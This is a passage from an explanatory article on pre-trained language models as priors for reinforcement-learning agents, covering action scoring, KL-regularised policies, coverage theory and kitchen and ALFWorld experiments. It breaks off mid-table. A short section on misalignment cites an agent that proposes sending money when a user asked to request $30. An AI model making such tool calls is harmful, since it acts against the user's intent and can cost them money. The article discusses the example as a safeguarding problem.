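# Pre-trained language models as priors for decision-making agents: what they contribute, where they mislead, and how they are adapted

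## What is a prior for an agent, and how does a language model supply one?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, given the text so far. Developers pre-train the model by adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts a very large body of writing well. An agent is a program that repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation in return, starting from an initial observation. A prior is the set of probabilities one assigns before seeing any evidence from the case at hand. Researchers have used a pre-trained language model's probabilities as an agent's prior, which serves as its starting guess about what to do.

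The language model's guess is often good because people write a lot about cooking, cleaning and shopping. But the model predicts how a text continues, and a particular kitchen may not match what people have written about kitchens.

### A kitchen as a decision problem

In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed an agent in a simulated kitchen adapted from the game Overcooked. The kitchen is a grid of seven by seven squares with one tomato, one bowl, one cutting board and a delivery counter. The agent must serve a tomato salad. The state is a complete description of the kitchen at one moment, including where everything stands and whether the tomato is chopped. The agent's observation is only part of this, the five-by-five square around it. It has five actions: get the tomato, get the bowl, go to the cutting board, chop, and deliver. The environment, meaning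 everything the agent acts on, returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent earns 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for delivering the right dish. It loses 0.1 for delivering a wrong item and 0.001 at every time step.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, usually starting from one that picks actions at random. The direct route to a salad takes six actions: fetch the tomato, go to the board, chop, pick the tomato up again, take the bowl, deliver. An agent choosing uniformly at random among five actions would produce that exact sequence once in 15,625 tries on average. Detours can also end in a salad, so the real odds are better, but the agent still has to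 reach the +1 reward by chance before it can learn anything from it.

Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results to learn about them. An agent is sample-efficient if it needs little interaction with the environment to reach a given level of performance. Much of what it has to learn is contained in the action value Q(s,a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on.

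A prior gives an agent initial preferences among actions, so it doesn't have to start by acting at random. In a cooking task, for example, a language model trained on text that includes recipes can favour picking up the tomato over delivering nothing before the agent has made a move. How much exploration this saves depends on the prior's coverage, which is the share of its probability that falls on good behaviour.

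An engineer can freeze the model's weights, using it as a frozen prior while another component learns from experience, or train the model further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example trajectories. Reinforcement learning on task reward trains it by trial and error, using a score from the environment or an automatic checker. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a score from a second model, which developers have fitted to people's judgements. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources such training needs by freezing each original weight matrix W and training only a small added product BA of two thin matrices.

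### From text probabilities to action probabilities

A language model gives probabilities for tokens, but the agent needs probabilities for the kitchen's five commands. One way to get them is to have the model score every allowed command. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) did this in a real kitchen, for a robot with a set of short skills that had descriptions such as "pick up the sponge". A model that writes freely may suggest using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink even if there isn't one in the room. The paper's system instead computes how probable each skill description is as the next step of the model's reply, so every candidate is at least something the robot has a skill for.

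The score of a command is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

P(action | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores for all allowed commands gives a proper policy. In the salad kitchen, Tan and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a prompt that ends with "you should first". The prompt describes the room, the tomato on the table and the agent's empty hands. For "pick up the tomato", the five token probabilities were 13.73%, 77.67%, 72.82%, 28.54% and 98.87%, which multiply to about 2.2%. The score for "take the bowl" was about 1.8%. After this division, the two commands had almost all of the probability.

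Multiplying word probabilities penalizes longer action names, because each extra word multiplies the score by a number below 1. If every word had probability one half, a three-word name would score 1/8 and a six-word name 1/64, whatever the merits of the two actions. This matters when the agent is holding the unchopped tomato. The right move is "put the tomato on the cutting board", which has seven words, and a tempting wrong one is "serve the dish", which has three. The typical (geometric mean) probability per word is 0.47 for the right move and 0.14 for the wrong one. Yet the raw products differ by less than a factor of two, and the wrong move gets 31% of the policy's probability. Tan and colleagues warn that an agent that happens to sample this mistake several times may learn to avoid the situation altogether and refuse to pick up the tomato.

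To correct this, they divide the logarithm of each command's score by the number of words in the command, which amounts to comparing probabilities per word. In the example, this cuts "serve the dish" from 31% to 17% and leaves the right move at 57%. Dividing by the number of tokens, the more obvious choice, overcorrects. LLaMA's vocabulary splits "chop" into "ch" and "op", where "ch" has a probability between 0 and 20% and "op" then follows with 90 to 99%. Dividing by tokens would therefore favor the command because its second token is nearly certain.

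The table gives the policy at the very first step, in per cent, as Tan and colleagues report it.

| Command | Words | Tokens | Raw product | Divided by tokens | Divided by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the tomato | 4 | 5 | 55.24 | 48.34 | 49.61 |
| take the bowl | 3 | 4 | 44.66 | 37.87 | 33.61 |
| walk to the cutting board | 5 | 5 | 0.09 | 13.33 | 16.56 |
| serve nothing | 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
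| chop nothing | 2 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The action of walking to the cutting board has as many tokens as "pick up the tomato", so length cannot explain most of the gap between them in the raw column. The walk scored low because "walk" had a probability of only 0.06% as the opening word. Normalisation still raises the action's probability to 13% or 17%, because taking a fifth root pulls all probabilities closer together, even though walking there with empty hands is a wasted move. The correction for length therefore also flattens the prior, so the agent explores more and relies less on whatever the model had right.

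The prior in the table comes partly from LLaMA and partly from how Tan and colleagues worded the prompt and the commands. They mentioned the bowl in the sentence about the goal because the agent could not see it from where it stood, and they phrased two useless commands as "serve nothing" and "chop nothing" to lower their probabilities.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) also scored commands, using a text version of a grid world with six commands, such as "turn left" and "go forward". The commands are about equally long, so the length problem hardly arises. They weighed scoring against adding a new output layer with one output per action. The new layer is faster because it needs only one pass through the model for all actions, while scoring needs one pass per action. Scoring, however, uses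 only operations that the model learned in pre-training, and it works for any set of commands without changing the network.

The other approach is to let the model write freely and then map its text to an allowed action. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tried this in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic kinds of action. The model's text often made sense but could not be executed. For example, it wrote "open TV" instead of "switch on TV", and "microwave the chocolate milk", which corresponds to no single command. To fix this, they used a second, smaller language model to convert each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The system samples several phrases for the next step and picks the allowed action with the best combined score for similarity to a phrase and that phrase's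 average log-probability. It adds this action to the prompt before asking for the next step. If the best score falls below a threshold, the plan ends.

The share of plans that the simulator could execute rose from 18% to 79%, but human judges found the plans somewhat less correct. The executability figure does not reflect this loss. Huang and colleagues note that even a program that sends the agent wandering around the house is highly executable.

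In this second approach, the prior probability of an action is the total probability of all the texts that map to it. "Grab the tomato" and "pick up the tomato" both count, while scoring counts only the exact wording on the list. Mapping also works when token probabilities are unavailable, as they generally are for commercial models accessed through an API. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case.

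There is one direct comparison of generating and mapping with scoring, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024). It tested both methods with the same model, Qwen-1.5 7B, on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores with up to 50 allowed actions at a time. On tasks such as putting a cellphone on an armchair, generating and mapping won 19% of games and scoring won none. The comparison may be unfair to scoring, because the printed formula takes exponentials of the raw probabilities, whereas Carta and colleagues take exponentials of the log-probabilities. With the printed formula, raw scores of 0.022 and 0.00003 become 1.022 and 1.00003, so the two actions are almost equally likely to be chosen. If the experiment used the formula as printed, its result is weak evidence about how scoring performs when implemented properly.

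### Combining the prior with experience

Once an agent has tried some actions and estimated their values, the prior may give the highest probability to one action while the value estimates are highest for another. A standard way to combine the two is to choose the policy that maximises expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the prior, multiplied by a number α that sets the penalty's strength. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

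Fix one state and write p(a) for the prior and π(a) for the policy. The task is to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log( π(a) / p(a) ), subject to Σ π(a) = 1.

The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(a) and set the result to zero:

Q(a) − α ( log( π(a) / p(a) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

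Rearranging gives log π(a) = log p(a) + Q(a)/α + a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials gives the rule:

policy(a|s) ∝ prior(a|s) × exp( Q(s,a) / α ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every action and divides each result by the total, Z. A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum, but *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves it by rewriting the objective as α log Z minus α times the KL divergence between π and the policy that the rule gives. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest only when the two policies are the same, so the rule gives the one best policy.

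This example uses invented numbers to show how it behaves. The agent holds a lettuce, and a chopped tomato lies on the nearer of two cutting boards. In this kitchen each board holds only one item, so putting the lettuce next to the tomato achieves nothing (value 0), even though a cook would normally do it (prior 0.70). Carrying the lettuce to the other board works (value 1, prior 0.25), and so does clearing the nearer board first (value 1, prior 0.05).

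| Action | Prior | Value | Policy at α = 0.5 | Policy at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lettuce next to tomato | 0.70 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.586 |
| lettuce to the other board | 0.25 | 1 | 0.633 | 0.345 |
| clear the nearer board first | 0.05 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.069 |

At α = 0.5, a value of 1 multiplies the prior by e², about 7.4, and the agent mostly chooses actions that work. At α = 2 the factor is only 1.65, and the agent still often follows its useless habit. The two successful actions keep their ratio of five to one in both columns because they have the same value, so the ratio depends only on the prior. At α = 0.5, the objective can be calculated by hand as 0.30 for keeping the prior unchanged, 0.31 for always going to the other board, and 0.54 for the mixture in the table.

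An action with prior zero stays at zero, because the rule multiplies the prior by exp(Q/α). A language model rarely gives a phrase a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has almost the same effect. If values lie between 0 and 1, experience can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most e^(1/α). At α = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, far too small to make up for a prior of one in a million. Sampling restricts the choice further. Yan and colleagues draw a handful of candidate actions from the language model and then choose among them with weights exp(Q/α), a procedure that approaches the rule as the number of candidates grows. With five candidates, an action that the model did not propose has no chance at that step.

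For tasks with several steps, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same form at every step, provided that Q counts future rewards minus future KL penalties. Hwang and colleagues apply the form to whole trajectories, with the total reward in place of Q. In a closely related method, the kitchen robot of Ahn and colleagues multiplies the language model's probability for a skill by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state, then picks the skill with the highest product. The form reduces to this product when Q/α is the logarithm of that estimated chance.

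*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the full sense in which a pre-trained model is a prior. Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior by multiplying it by the probability of the evidence and dividing by a constant. Here the evidence is the statement "this output is optimal", and its probability for a given output is exp(reward), with rewards of zero or less so that the result is a valid probability. The pre-trained model is the prior, and the tuned policy is the posterior, which equals prior × exp(reward) divided by the constant.

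This view usefully separates the target from the method of reaching it. Training the weights with a KL penalty approximates the posterior with a new model, while reweighting or discarding samples from the frozen model approximates the same posterior. An engineer can therefore check whether the posterior is the right target before checking how well a method approximates it.

Korbak and colleagues also use the argument to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even when the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. This is a serious defect in a system that writes text, but less clearly one in a kitchen agent, which can acceptably make a salad the same way every time. The better reason for an agent to stay near the prior is that its value estimates are poor early on.

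The Bayesian analogy is imperfect here. In ordinary inference, accumulating evidence eventually overwhelms the prior, but nothing in the derivation of this rule lowers α as the agent's knowledge improves. An agent at α = 2 that knows the values in the table with certainty still puts the lettuce on the full board 59% of the time. Someone therefore has to choose α, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective so far offers limited guidance on such settings.

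### Two senses of misalignment

The lettuce example is a case of environment misalignment, a mismatch between what the model's probabilities lead the agent to expect and the actual actions, rules or goals of the task. *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gap between the next state the agent expects and the next state the environment produces. The paper's example comes from ALFWorld, which responds to an invalid command with "Nothing happens". Agents take this to mean that the place is empty, when they have actually broken a rule of the game.

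Korbak and colleagues use "aligning" in the sense more familiar from public debate, to mean fitting a model to human preferences. Their examples of failure are offensive, harmful or dishonest text. A model can easily be aligned in one sense but not the other. It may never write an offensive sentence and still put lettuce on a full board. An agent that has mastered every rule of the kitchen would also serve a salad to a customer who is allergic to it if the reward took no account of allergies.

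Correction also comes from different sources. An agent that tries to put the lettuce on the board and fails will find out from the kitchen itself. An environment gives no feedback on offensiveness unless people add it, which is why RLHF needs a reward model fitted to human judgements. Carta and colleagues also note that in RLHF the next state is the text so far plus one more token, whereas an agent in an environment has to discover the environment's dynamics.

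A third use of "misalignment" has appeared with agents that operate software. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies the word to tool calls that do not fit the user's request. For example, a user asks the agent to request $30, and the agent proposes a transfer that would send money instead. The agent has misread what the user wanted, although the payment system would have worked as designed.

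## Why should learning to predict text reduce the need for exploration?

Suppose a task offers 50 actions at every step, gives a reward only at the end, and has one correct sequence of ten actions. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random needs 50¹⁰ attempts on average, or about 10¹⁷, to find that sequence, which would take some 3,000 years at a million attempts a second. An agent whose prior gives each correct step a probability of 0.5 needs an average of 2¹⁰ attempts, or 1,024. The prior shortens the search by a factor of nearly 10¹⁴ even though it picks a wrong action half the time.

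This reduction is easy to lose because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If the prior gives one of the ten steps a probability of 0.0001 and the other nine 0.5, the average number of attempts rises to 5.12 million.

These figures assume that a single wrong action ruins the attempt, but in many environments the agent can recover. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent that gives an invalid command can try something else. The table therefore includes two other cases. In one, wrong actions change nothing and the agent has 30 steps per attempt. In the other, the environment confirms each correct step, and the agent keeps its progress while it searches for the next one.

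| Probability of the correct action | Attempts, if any mistake is fatal | Attempts of 30 steps, if mistakes are harmless | Single actions, if each correct step is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 at every step (random play) | about 10¹⁷ | about 5 billion | 500 |
| 0.5 at every step | 1,024 | about 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 at nine steps, 0.0001 at one | 5.12 million | about 800 | 10,018 |

If the environment confirms each correct step, the numbers of actions needed for the ten steps add up instead of multiplying, and random play becomes practical. The prior with one bad step is then worse than no prior, because it takes 10,000 actions to find a step that random play would find in 50. So the value of a prior also depends on the feedback.

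### What coverage does and does not save

The coverage coefficient expresses this arithmetic for any task. It is the largest ratio, over all prompts x and responses y, of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's probability:

C = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

The reference policy here is the pre-trained model. Suppose a response is a whole ten-step sequence and the optimal policy always produces the correct one. The prior that gives the correct action probability 0.5 at each step then has C = 2^10 = 1,024, which is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the model to get a good one.

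Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use this coefficient with an optimal policy kept near the prior by a KL penalty. If success earns a reward of 1 and the penalty strength α is 0.1, the optimal policy plays the correct sequence 96% of the time and C is 979. At α = 0.5, it plays the sequence only 0.7% of the time and C is 7.3. A low coefficient can therefore mean that the prior is good, or only that the penalized optimal policy rarely succeeds.

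They separately count the responses an algorithm draws from the model, as a measure of computation, and the responses for which it requests a reward. They prove a lower bound on the number of draws using an example with a single high-reward response that the base model rarely produces. An algorithm can find this response in only three ways. It can search the parameter space for a setting that makes the response likely, which takes a number of draws exponential in the number of parameters. It can draw about C responses from the base model until the high-reward one appears. Or it can request rewards for a large fraction of all possible responses. With a reward range of 1 and enough parameters, the number of draws is at least proportional to the smaller of C and e^(1/(2α)).

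The amount of reward data does not have to grow with C. Foster and colleagues show this with SpannerSampling, an algorithm that represents each response by d numbers, called its features. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but queries their rewards only when the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier queries left unexplored. Because there are only d dimensions, a limited number of queries covers these directions, however many pairs the algorithm draws. The algorithm then fits an estimate of the reward and uses it to accept or reject further samples from the base model. The number of draws grows with C, while the number of reward queries grows with d².

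Ordinary trial and error requests a reward for whatever it happens to sample, so poor coverage also increases the amount of reward data it needs. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same form for online DPO, a popular method of this kind. Some empirical evidence supports choosing samples deliberately. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compared random sampling from a base model with a method that seeks out diverse responses, and the diverse method made better use of the checker for most pairs of model and task.

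These results rest on assumptions that fit text generation better than they fit an agent acting in a kitchen. Foster and colleagues treat a complete response as a single choice and assume that the effect of each part is known in advance, as it is when a token is added to a text. They study linear softmax policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the base model times the exponential of a linear function of fixed features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. They also assume that the optimal policy has this form.

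For an agent, the assumption about known consequences matters most. SpannerSampling saves reward data by inspecting a complete response before deciding whether to request its reward. An agent in an unfamiliar kitchen cannot inspect a complete trajectory in advance, because the later steps depend on what it finds in the cupboards. It has to act the trajectory out, so every sample requires interaction with the environment. Coverage therefore probably governs how much experience the agent needs as well as how much computation, although the theorem does not establish this.

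Foster and colleagues have a result for step-by-step choices that replaces C with the largest ratio at any single step. That ratio is 2 instead of 1,024 in the ten-step example, and 10,000 instead of 5.12 million in the example with one bad step. Their algorithm also works in environments with several states, provided that a certain value function is linear in the features and that the agent can return at will to states it has visited. A simulator with a save function allows this, but a robot that has dropped the bowl can't return to the state before the drop.

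### Why next-token training can produce coverage

Developers train language models to minimise cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to real text. Coverage is not part of this objective, but *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why minimising cross-entropy can still produce good coverage.

They replace the single worst ratio with a coverage profile. Draw a prompt x and a response y from the distribution π that the model should cover, and let π̂ be the model. Then

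Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

The profile at N is the share of the target behaviour that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so lower is better. For example, there might be 100 equally weighted tasks with one correct sequence each, where the model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the correct sequence on 90 of them and a 1 in 5.12 million chance on the other ten. The coverage coefficient is 5.12 million, which reflects only the ten hard tasks. The profile at N = 10,000 is 10%, and 10,000 attempts per task would indeed solve nearly all of the 90 easier tasks and almost none of the hard ones. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the shortfall of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, matches the profile up to constant factors.

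One route from cross-entropy to coverage goes through KL divergence. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence of the data distribution from the model, plus a constant that no model can remove. For N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

To prove this, let p = Cov_N. The responses that the model makes at least N times too rare contribute at least p log N to the KL divergence. The other responses can contribute a negative amount, but no less than (1−p) log(1−p), which is at least −p. The KL divergence is therefore at least p log N − p = p log(N/e).

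This guarantee is too weak to explain much, because KL divergence over a whole sequence usually grows with the sequence's length. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. The bound then allows the model to miss 39% of the target behaviour even at N = 1 million. Reducing this to 5% would take N = e¹⁰¹, or about 10⁴⁴ attempts.

Coverage can be far better than the bound suggests, as Chen and colleagues show with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 1% of the time and the training data has 50 tosses. With probability 0.61 the data contains no heads, and the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite because heads can still occur, yet the model covers all but the 1% of tosses that land heads. KL divergence is an average that one rare outcome can dominate, while the coverage profile measures how often the model gives an outcome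 far too little probability.

The main theorem extends this to models of sequences. Each training example whose probability a model underestimates by a factor of N lowers its log-likelihood by log N, compared with the true distribution. The model could offset this only by assigning other training examples more than their true probability, and chance patterns in the data allow only a small gain from doing so. The model that fits the data best therefore cannot underestimate many examples this badly. The resulting bound on Cov_N shrinks as the number of examples grows, and part of it shrinks further as N rises. The bound does not explicitly depend on sequence length, although a richer class of models needs more data.

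The theorem applies to the best-fitting model and assumes that the model class contains the true distribution. Actual training uses gradient updates, usually with about one pass through the data. For a simplified model trained this way, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can bring back the dependence on length, and that rescaling the gradients removes it.

They also trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task and recorded KL divergence, the coverage profile and Pass@N (the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts). KL divergence improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. When they compared three sequence lengths, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length while coverage stayed about the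 same. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but computing the coverage profile directly requires knowing the true distribution, which the researchers knew for this task and nobody knows for web text.

### The training text must contain the behaviour

So far this argument shows only that a model covers its training text. It covers a task only if that text contains good behaviour for the task, which Chen and colleagues assume rather than prove. In their example, the data distribution has a 10% chance of producing a correct response. If the model underestimates the probability of a share ε of the data by a factor of at least N/10, the error on the task is 10ε, or 10% when ε = 0.01. If the data produced a correct response one time in a million, ε would be multiplied by a million, and the guarantee would be useless for any realistic ε.

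People have written a lot about heating food, but very little of it in the command format of a particular game. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 64 attempts at each ALFWorld task without further training. When the prompt listed the allowed actions, single attempts succeeded 11.5% of the time, and the model solved 56.2% of tasks at least once. When the prompt gave only the format for actions, these figures fell to 0.02% and 1.1%, and 98% of the steps failed to execute an action. The model had the same household knowledge in both conditions, so most of the useful coverage came from the list of actions.

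Even with the list, success rates varied widely between tasks. The model solved 56% of tasks within 64 attempts, but it would have solved nearly all of them if every task had an 11.5% chance of success per attempt. It succeeded in 30% of attempts at the simplest kind of task, placing one object, but in only 0.15% of attempts with two objects, or about once in 670. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how long the search will take on tasks where the prior is weak.

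Che and colleagues also tested the looser idea that an agent acts better once it predicts its environment better. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model to predict the true next observation and a second copy to predict observations from unrelated moments. They rewarded a third copy by coin flip.

| ALFWorld, actions listed | Correct predictions (%) | Success in one attempt (%) | Solved within 64 attempts (%) |
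|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Correct information about the environment helped a little in single attempts and not at all across 64 attempts. Most of the gain came from other effects of training. All three trained copies took far fewer failed actions and repeated themselves less. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, whose argument is about text that contains the good responses. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that can describe what happens in an environment will also act well in it.

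### Does the theory hold for agents that take many steps?

The guarantee from *The Coverage Principle* can hold even if a model fits a small share of its data poorly, and in a multi-step task that share may include the one action needed for success. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that this can happen when a policy learns by imitation. In their simplest case, the policy copies the frequency of each action in the demonstrations, so an action the demonstrator never took gets probability zero. For some tasks, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, the probability is at least 1/2 that every policy limited to the observed actions falls short of the demonstrator by more than ε. Reinforcement learning that starts from this policy's own attempts cannot correct the problem, because those attempts never include the missing action.

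Adding random actions solves the problem, but the noise has to be rare to preserve performance. Because it is also spread over all actions, any particular missing action hardly ever comes up. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add uncertainty where there are few demonstrations. Suppose a state has five possible actions and the demonstrator chose the same one all four times. Copying gives that action a probability of 1. Their estimate adds one imaginary observation of each action, which gives 5/9 to the observed action and 1/9 to each of the others. They mix a little of this estimate into the copied policy and prove that the mixture performs as well as copying, up to constant factors, with nearly the best possible coverage.

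In a simulated task where a robot lifts an object, a practical version of this raised success from 59% to 74% after 1,000 practice attempts. The policies tested were robot policies trained on demonstrations, not language models. Language models rarely give any phrase a probability of exactly zero. The result matters more for a language model fine-tuned on a small set of demonstrations than for one fresh from pre-training. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe their work as complementary to Chen and colleagues' and emphasize the case where there are few samples.

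In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) find that the amount of reward data needed does depend on coverage, whereas Foster and colleagues found that it need not. The results differ because Foster and colleagues assume that the reward varies smoothly with the features, so even a poor response gives information about better ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a checker that gives 1 to the single correct response and 0 to everything else, which is closer to a household task that an agent either completes or fails.

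With such a checker, the number of reward queries depends on how reliable the final model has to be. Suppose the base model's probability of answering correctly is below q for a fraction ε of the prompts. Getting the error rate down to ε then takes a number of queries that grows with 1/q. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, a 20% error rate requires on the order of 1,000 queries, since the model can fail the ten hard tasks. A 5% error rate requires on the order of 5 million. When the checker also confirms each correct step, the worst case for N steps with k options drops from kᴺ to N × k, or from 10¹⁷ to 500 in the first table. The base model then only has to give reasonable probability to each correct next step. These bounds hold for linear models with a clear margin between right and wrong tokens, and the checker's confirmations have to be accurate.

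Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model needs at most six draws on average to produce the best response. The paper then applies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of responses in proportion to their reward. The average reward rises throughout, but at first the probability of the best response falls to an exponentially small level as other responses gain. After that, almost no signal remains to raise it again. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the fall. Repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference to the latest policy does prevent it for the methods analysed. The proof covers only single responses,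 without interaction with an environment, so it suggests a risk for agents but does not establish that they will fail this way.

Evidence from multi-step agents suggests that single steps are often not the main weakness. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents before and after reinforcement learning and found that training mainly improved recovery from errors and the ability to keep going over long tasks, rather than the quality of every step. This fits the first table, where an agent with a 0.5 probability of choosing correctly at each step almost never succeeds if mistakes are fatal, but almost always does if it can recover within 30 steps.

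A complete theory for agents would combine coverage with unknown dynamics, but current work does so only partly. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for unknown transitions between states and for value estimates that cannot fit the truth exactly. Its guarantee bounds the total shortfall from the best KL-penalised policy, but not the number of samples an agent must draw from its prior. For multi-step tasks, the guarantee also assumes that the agent's confidence estimates are valid.

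A prior also cannot supply every fact about an unknown environment. If a key is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, an agent has a one in eight chance of opening the right one first, however much text it was trained on. It needs a search policy that responds to what it finds. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language-model agents often fail in unfamiliar environments because they act on prior knowledge before learning enough about their surroundings.

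## How much trial and error does pre-training save in experiments?

Measuring what pre-training saves requires two agents that learn the same task in the same way, only one of which starts from a pre-trained network. Carta and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind with their GLAM method. Their model, Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters (adjustable weights), is tiny by current standards, as are most of the models in the experiments below. These experiments show where savings can come from, but the amount saved may be different for current agents.

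### A pre-trained network against an untrained copy

In the text grid world, the agent is in a room with eight objects irrelevant to its goal. The agent reads descriptions such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward" and picks one of six commands. Goals include going to an object, picking one up, putting one next to another, doing two things in a stated order, and unlocking a door with the key of the right colour. The agent earns a reward only when it completes the goal, and the reward is larger if it took fewer steps.

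Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5 for 1.5 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They compared it with a network of nearly the same design without pre-training, and with two small agents of about one million parameters each. One small agent, DRRN, receives the same text as Flan-T5, while the other receives the room as a grid of numbers, which makes learning easier.

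| Agent | Input | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, pre-trained | text | 0.8 after 250,000 steps, 0.9 after about 600,000 |
| Flan-T5 design, not pre-trained | text | below 0.2 after 1.5 million |
| DRRN | text | below 0.2 after 1.5 million |
| Small PPO agent | grid of numbers | almost 0.4 after 1.5 million |

Network size alone can't explain the result, because the untrained copy is just as large, reads the same text and learns by the same method, yet still fails. Random play succeeds 15% of the time, so the copy had learned almost nothing after six times as many steps as Flan-T5 needed to reach 0.8. It might have needed ten times as many steps as Flan-T5 to get there, or a thousand times as many, so the experiment doesn't give a ratio for the savings.

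The untrained control also has a new output layer, whereas Flan-T5 scores the words of each command. Carta and colleagues made this change because an untrained network that scores words did not learn. To separate the two differences, they also gave the pre-trained network the new output layer and trained it on the "go to" task alone. This version took 250,000 steps to pull ahead of the untrained networks. The fast start therefore depended on scoring the command words, and pre-training the rest of the network helped only later.

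### What the prior contributed

Before any training, Flan-T5 succeeded in 11% of attempts on the mixed tasks, slightly worse than random play. Its prior still made learning much faster, apparently because the untuned model, given a "go to" goal, already put most of its probability on the three movement commands. It often preferred the wrong one, sometimes strongly, but training corrected this within a hundred updates. Choosing at random among three commands instead of six makes any particular ten-step sequence of those three 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more likely.

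Carta and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the number of useless commands. They trained agents on the "go to" task with only the three useful commands, with the usual six, and with nine, which included "sleep", "do nothing" and "think". Flan-T5 learned equally well each time, while the other agents got worse as the list grew. After 50,000 steps, Flan-T5's success rate was 0.35 higher than the next-best agent's with nine commands, but barely higher with three. So on this task, most of the early saving came from ignoring commands that a reader of English would know to ignore. The test used only two training runs per setting.

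Adding irrelevant objects had a similar but smaller effect. Raising their number from 4 to 16 cut average success over training by 14% for Flan-T5 and by 38% for the small PPO agent.

In another test, however, the researchers swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right", so the prior was wrong about both. Flan-T5 did worse at first but then converged about as fast as before. Knowing which way "left" goes evidently helped little, since a few updates could replace that knowledge. It helped more to know that both commands are for navigation, which the swap didn't change.

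The overall success rate somewhat overstates the agent's ability, because easy goals take fewer steps and so make up more of the completed attempts in the average. By the end of training, Flan-T5 had mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it had no reliable strategy for the locked door. On the "go to" task, a version with 80 million parameters gained much less from pre-training than those with 780 million and 3 billion.

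### Which changes the trained agent could handle

Carta and colleagues then changed the wording of the tasks without further training.

| Test | Trained Flan-T5 | Random play |
|---|---|---|
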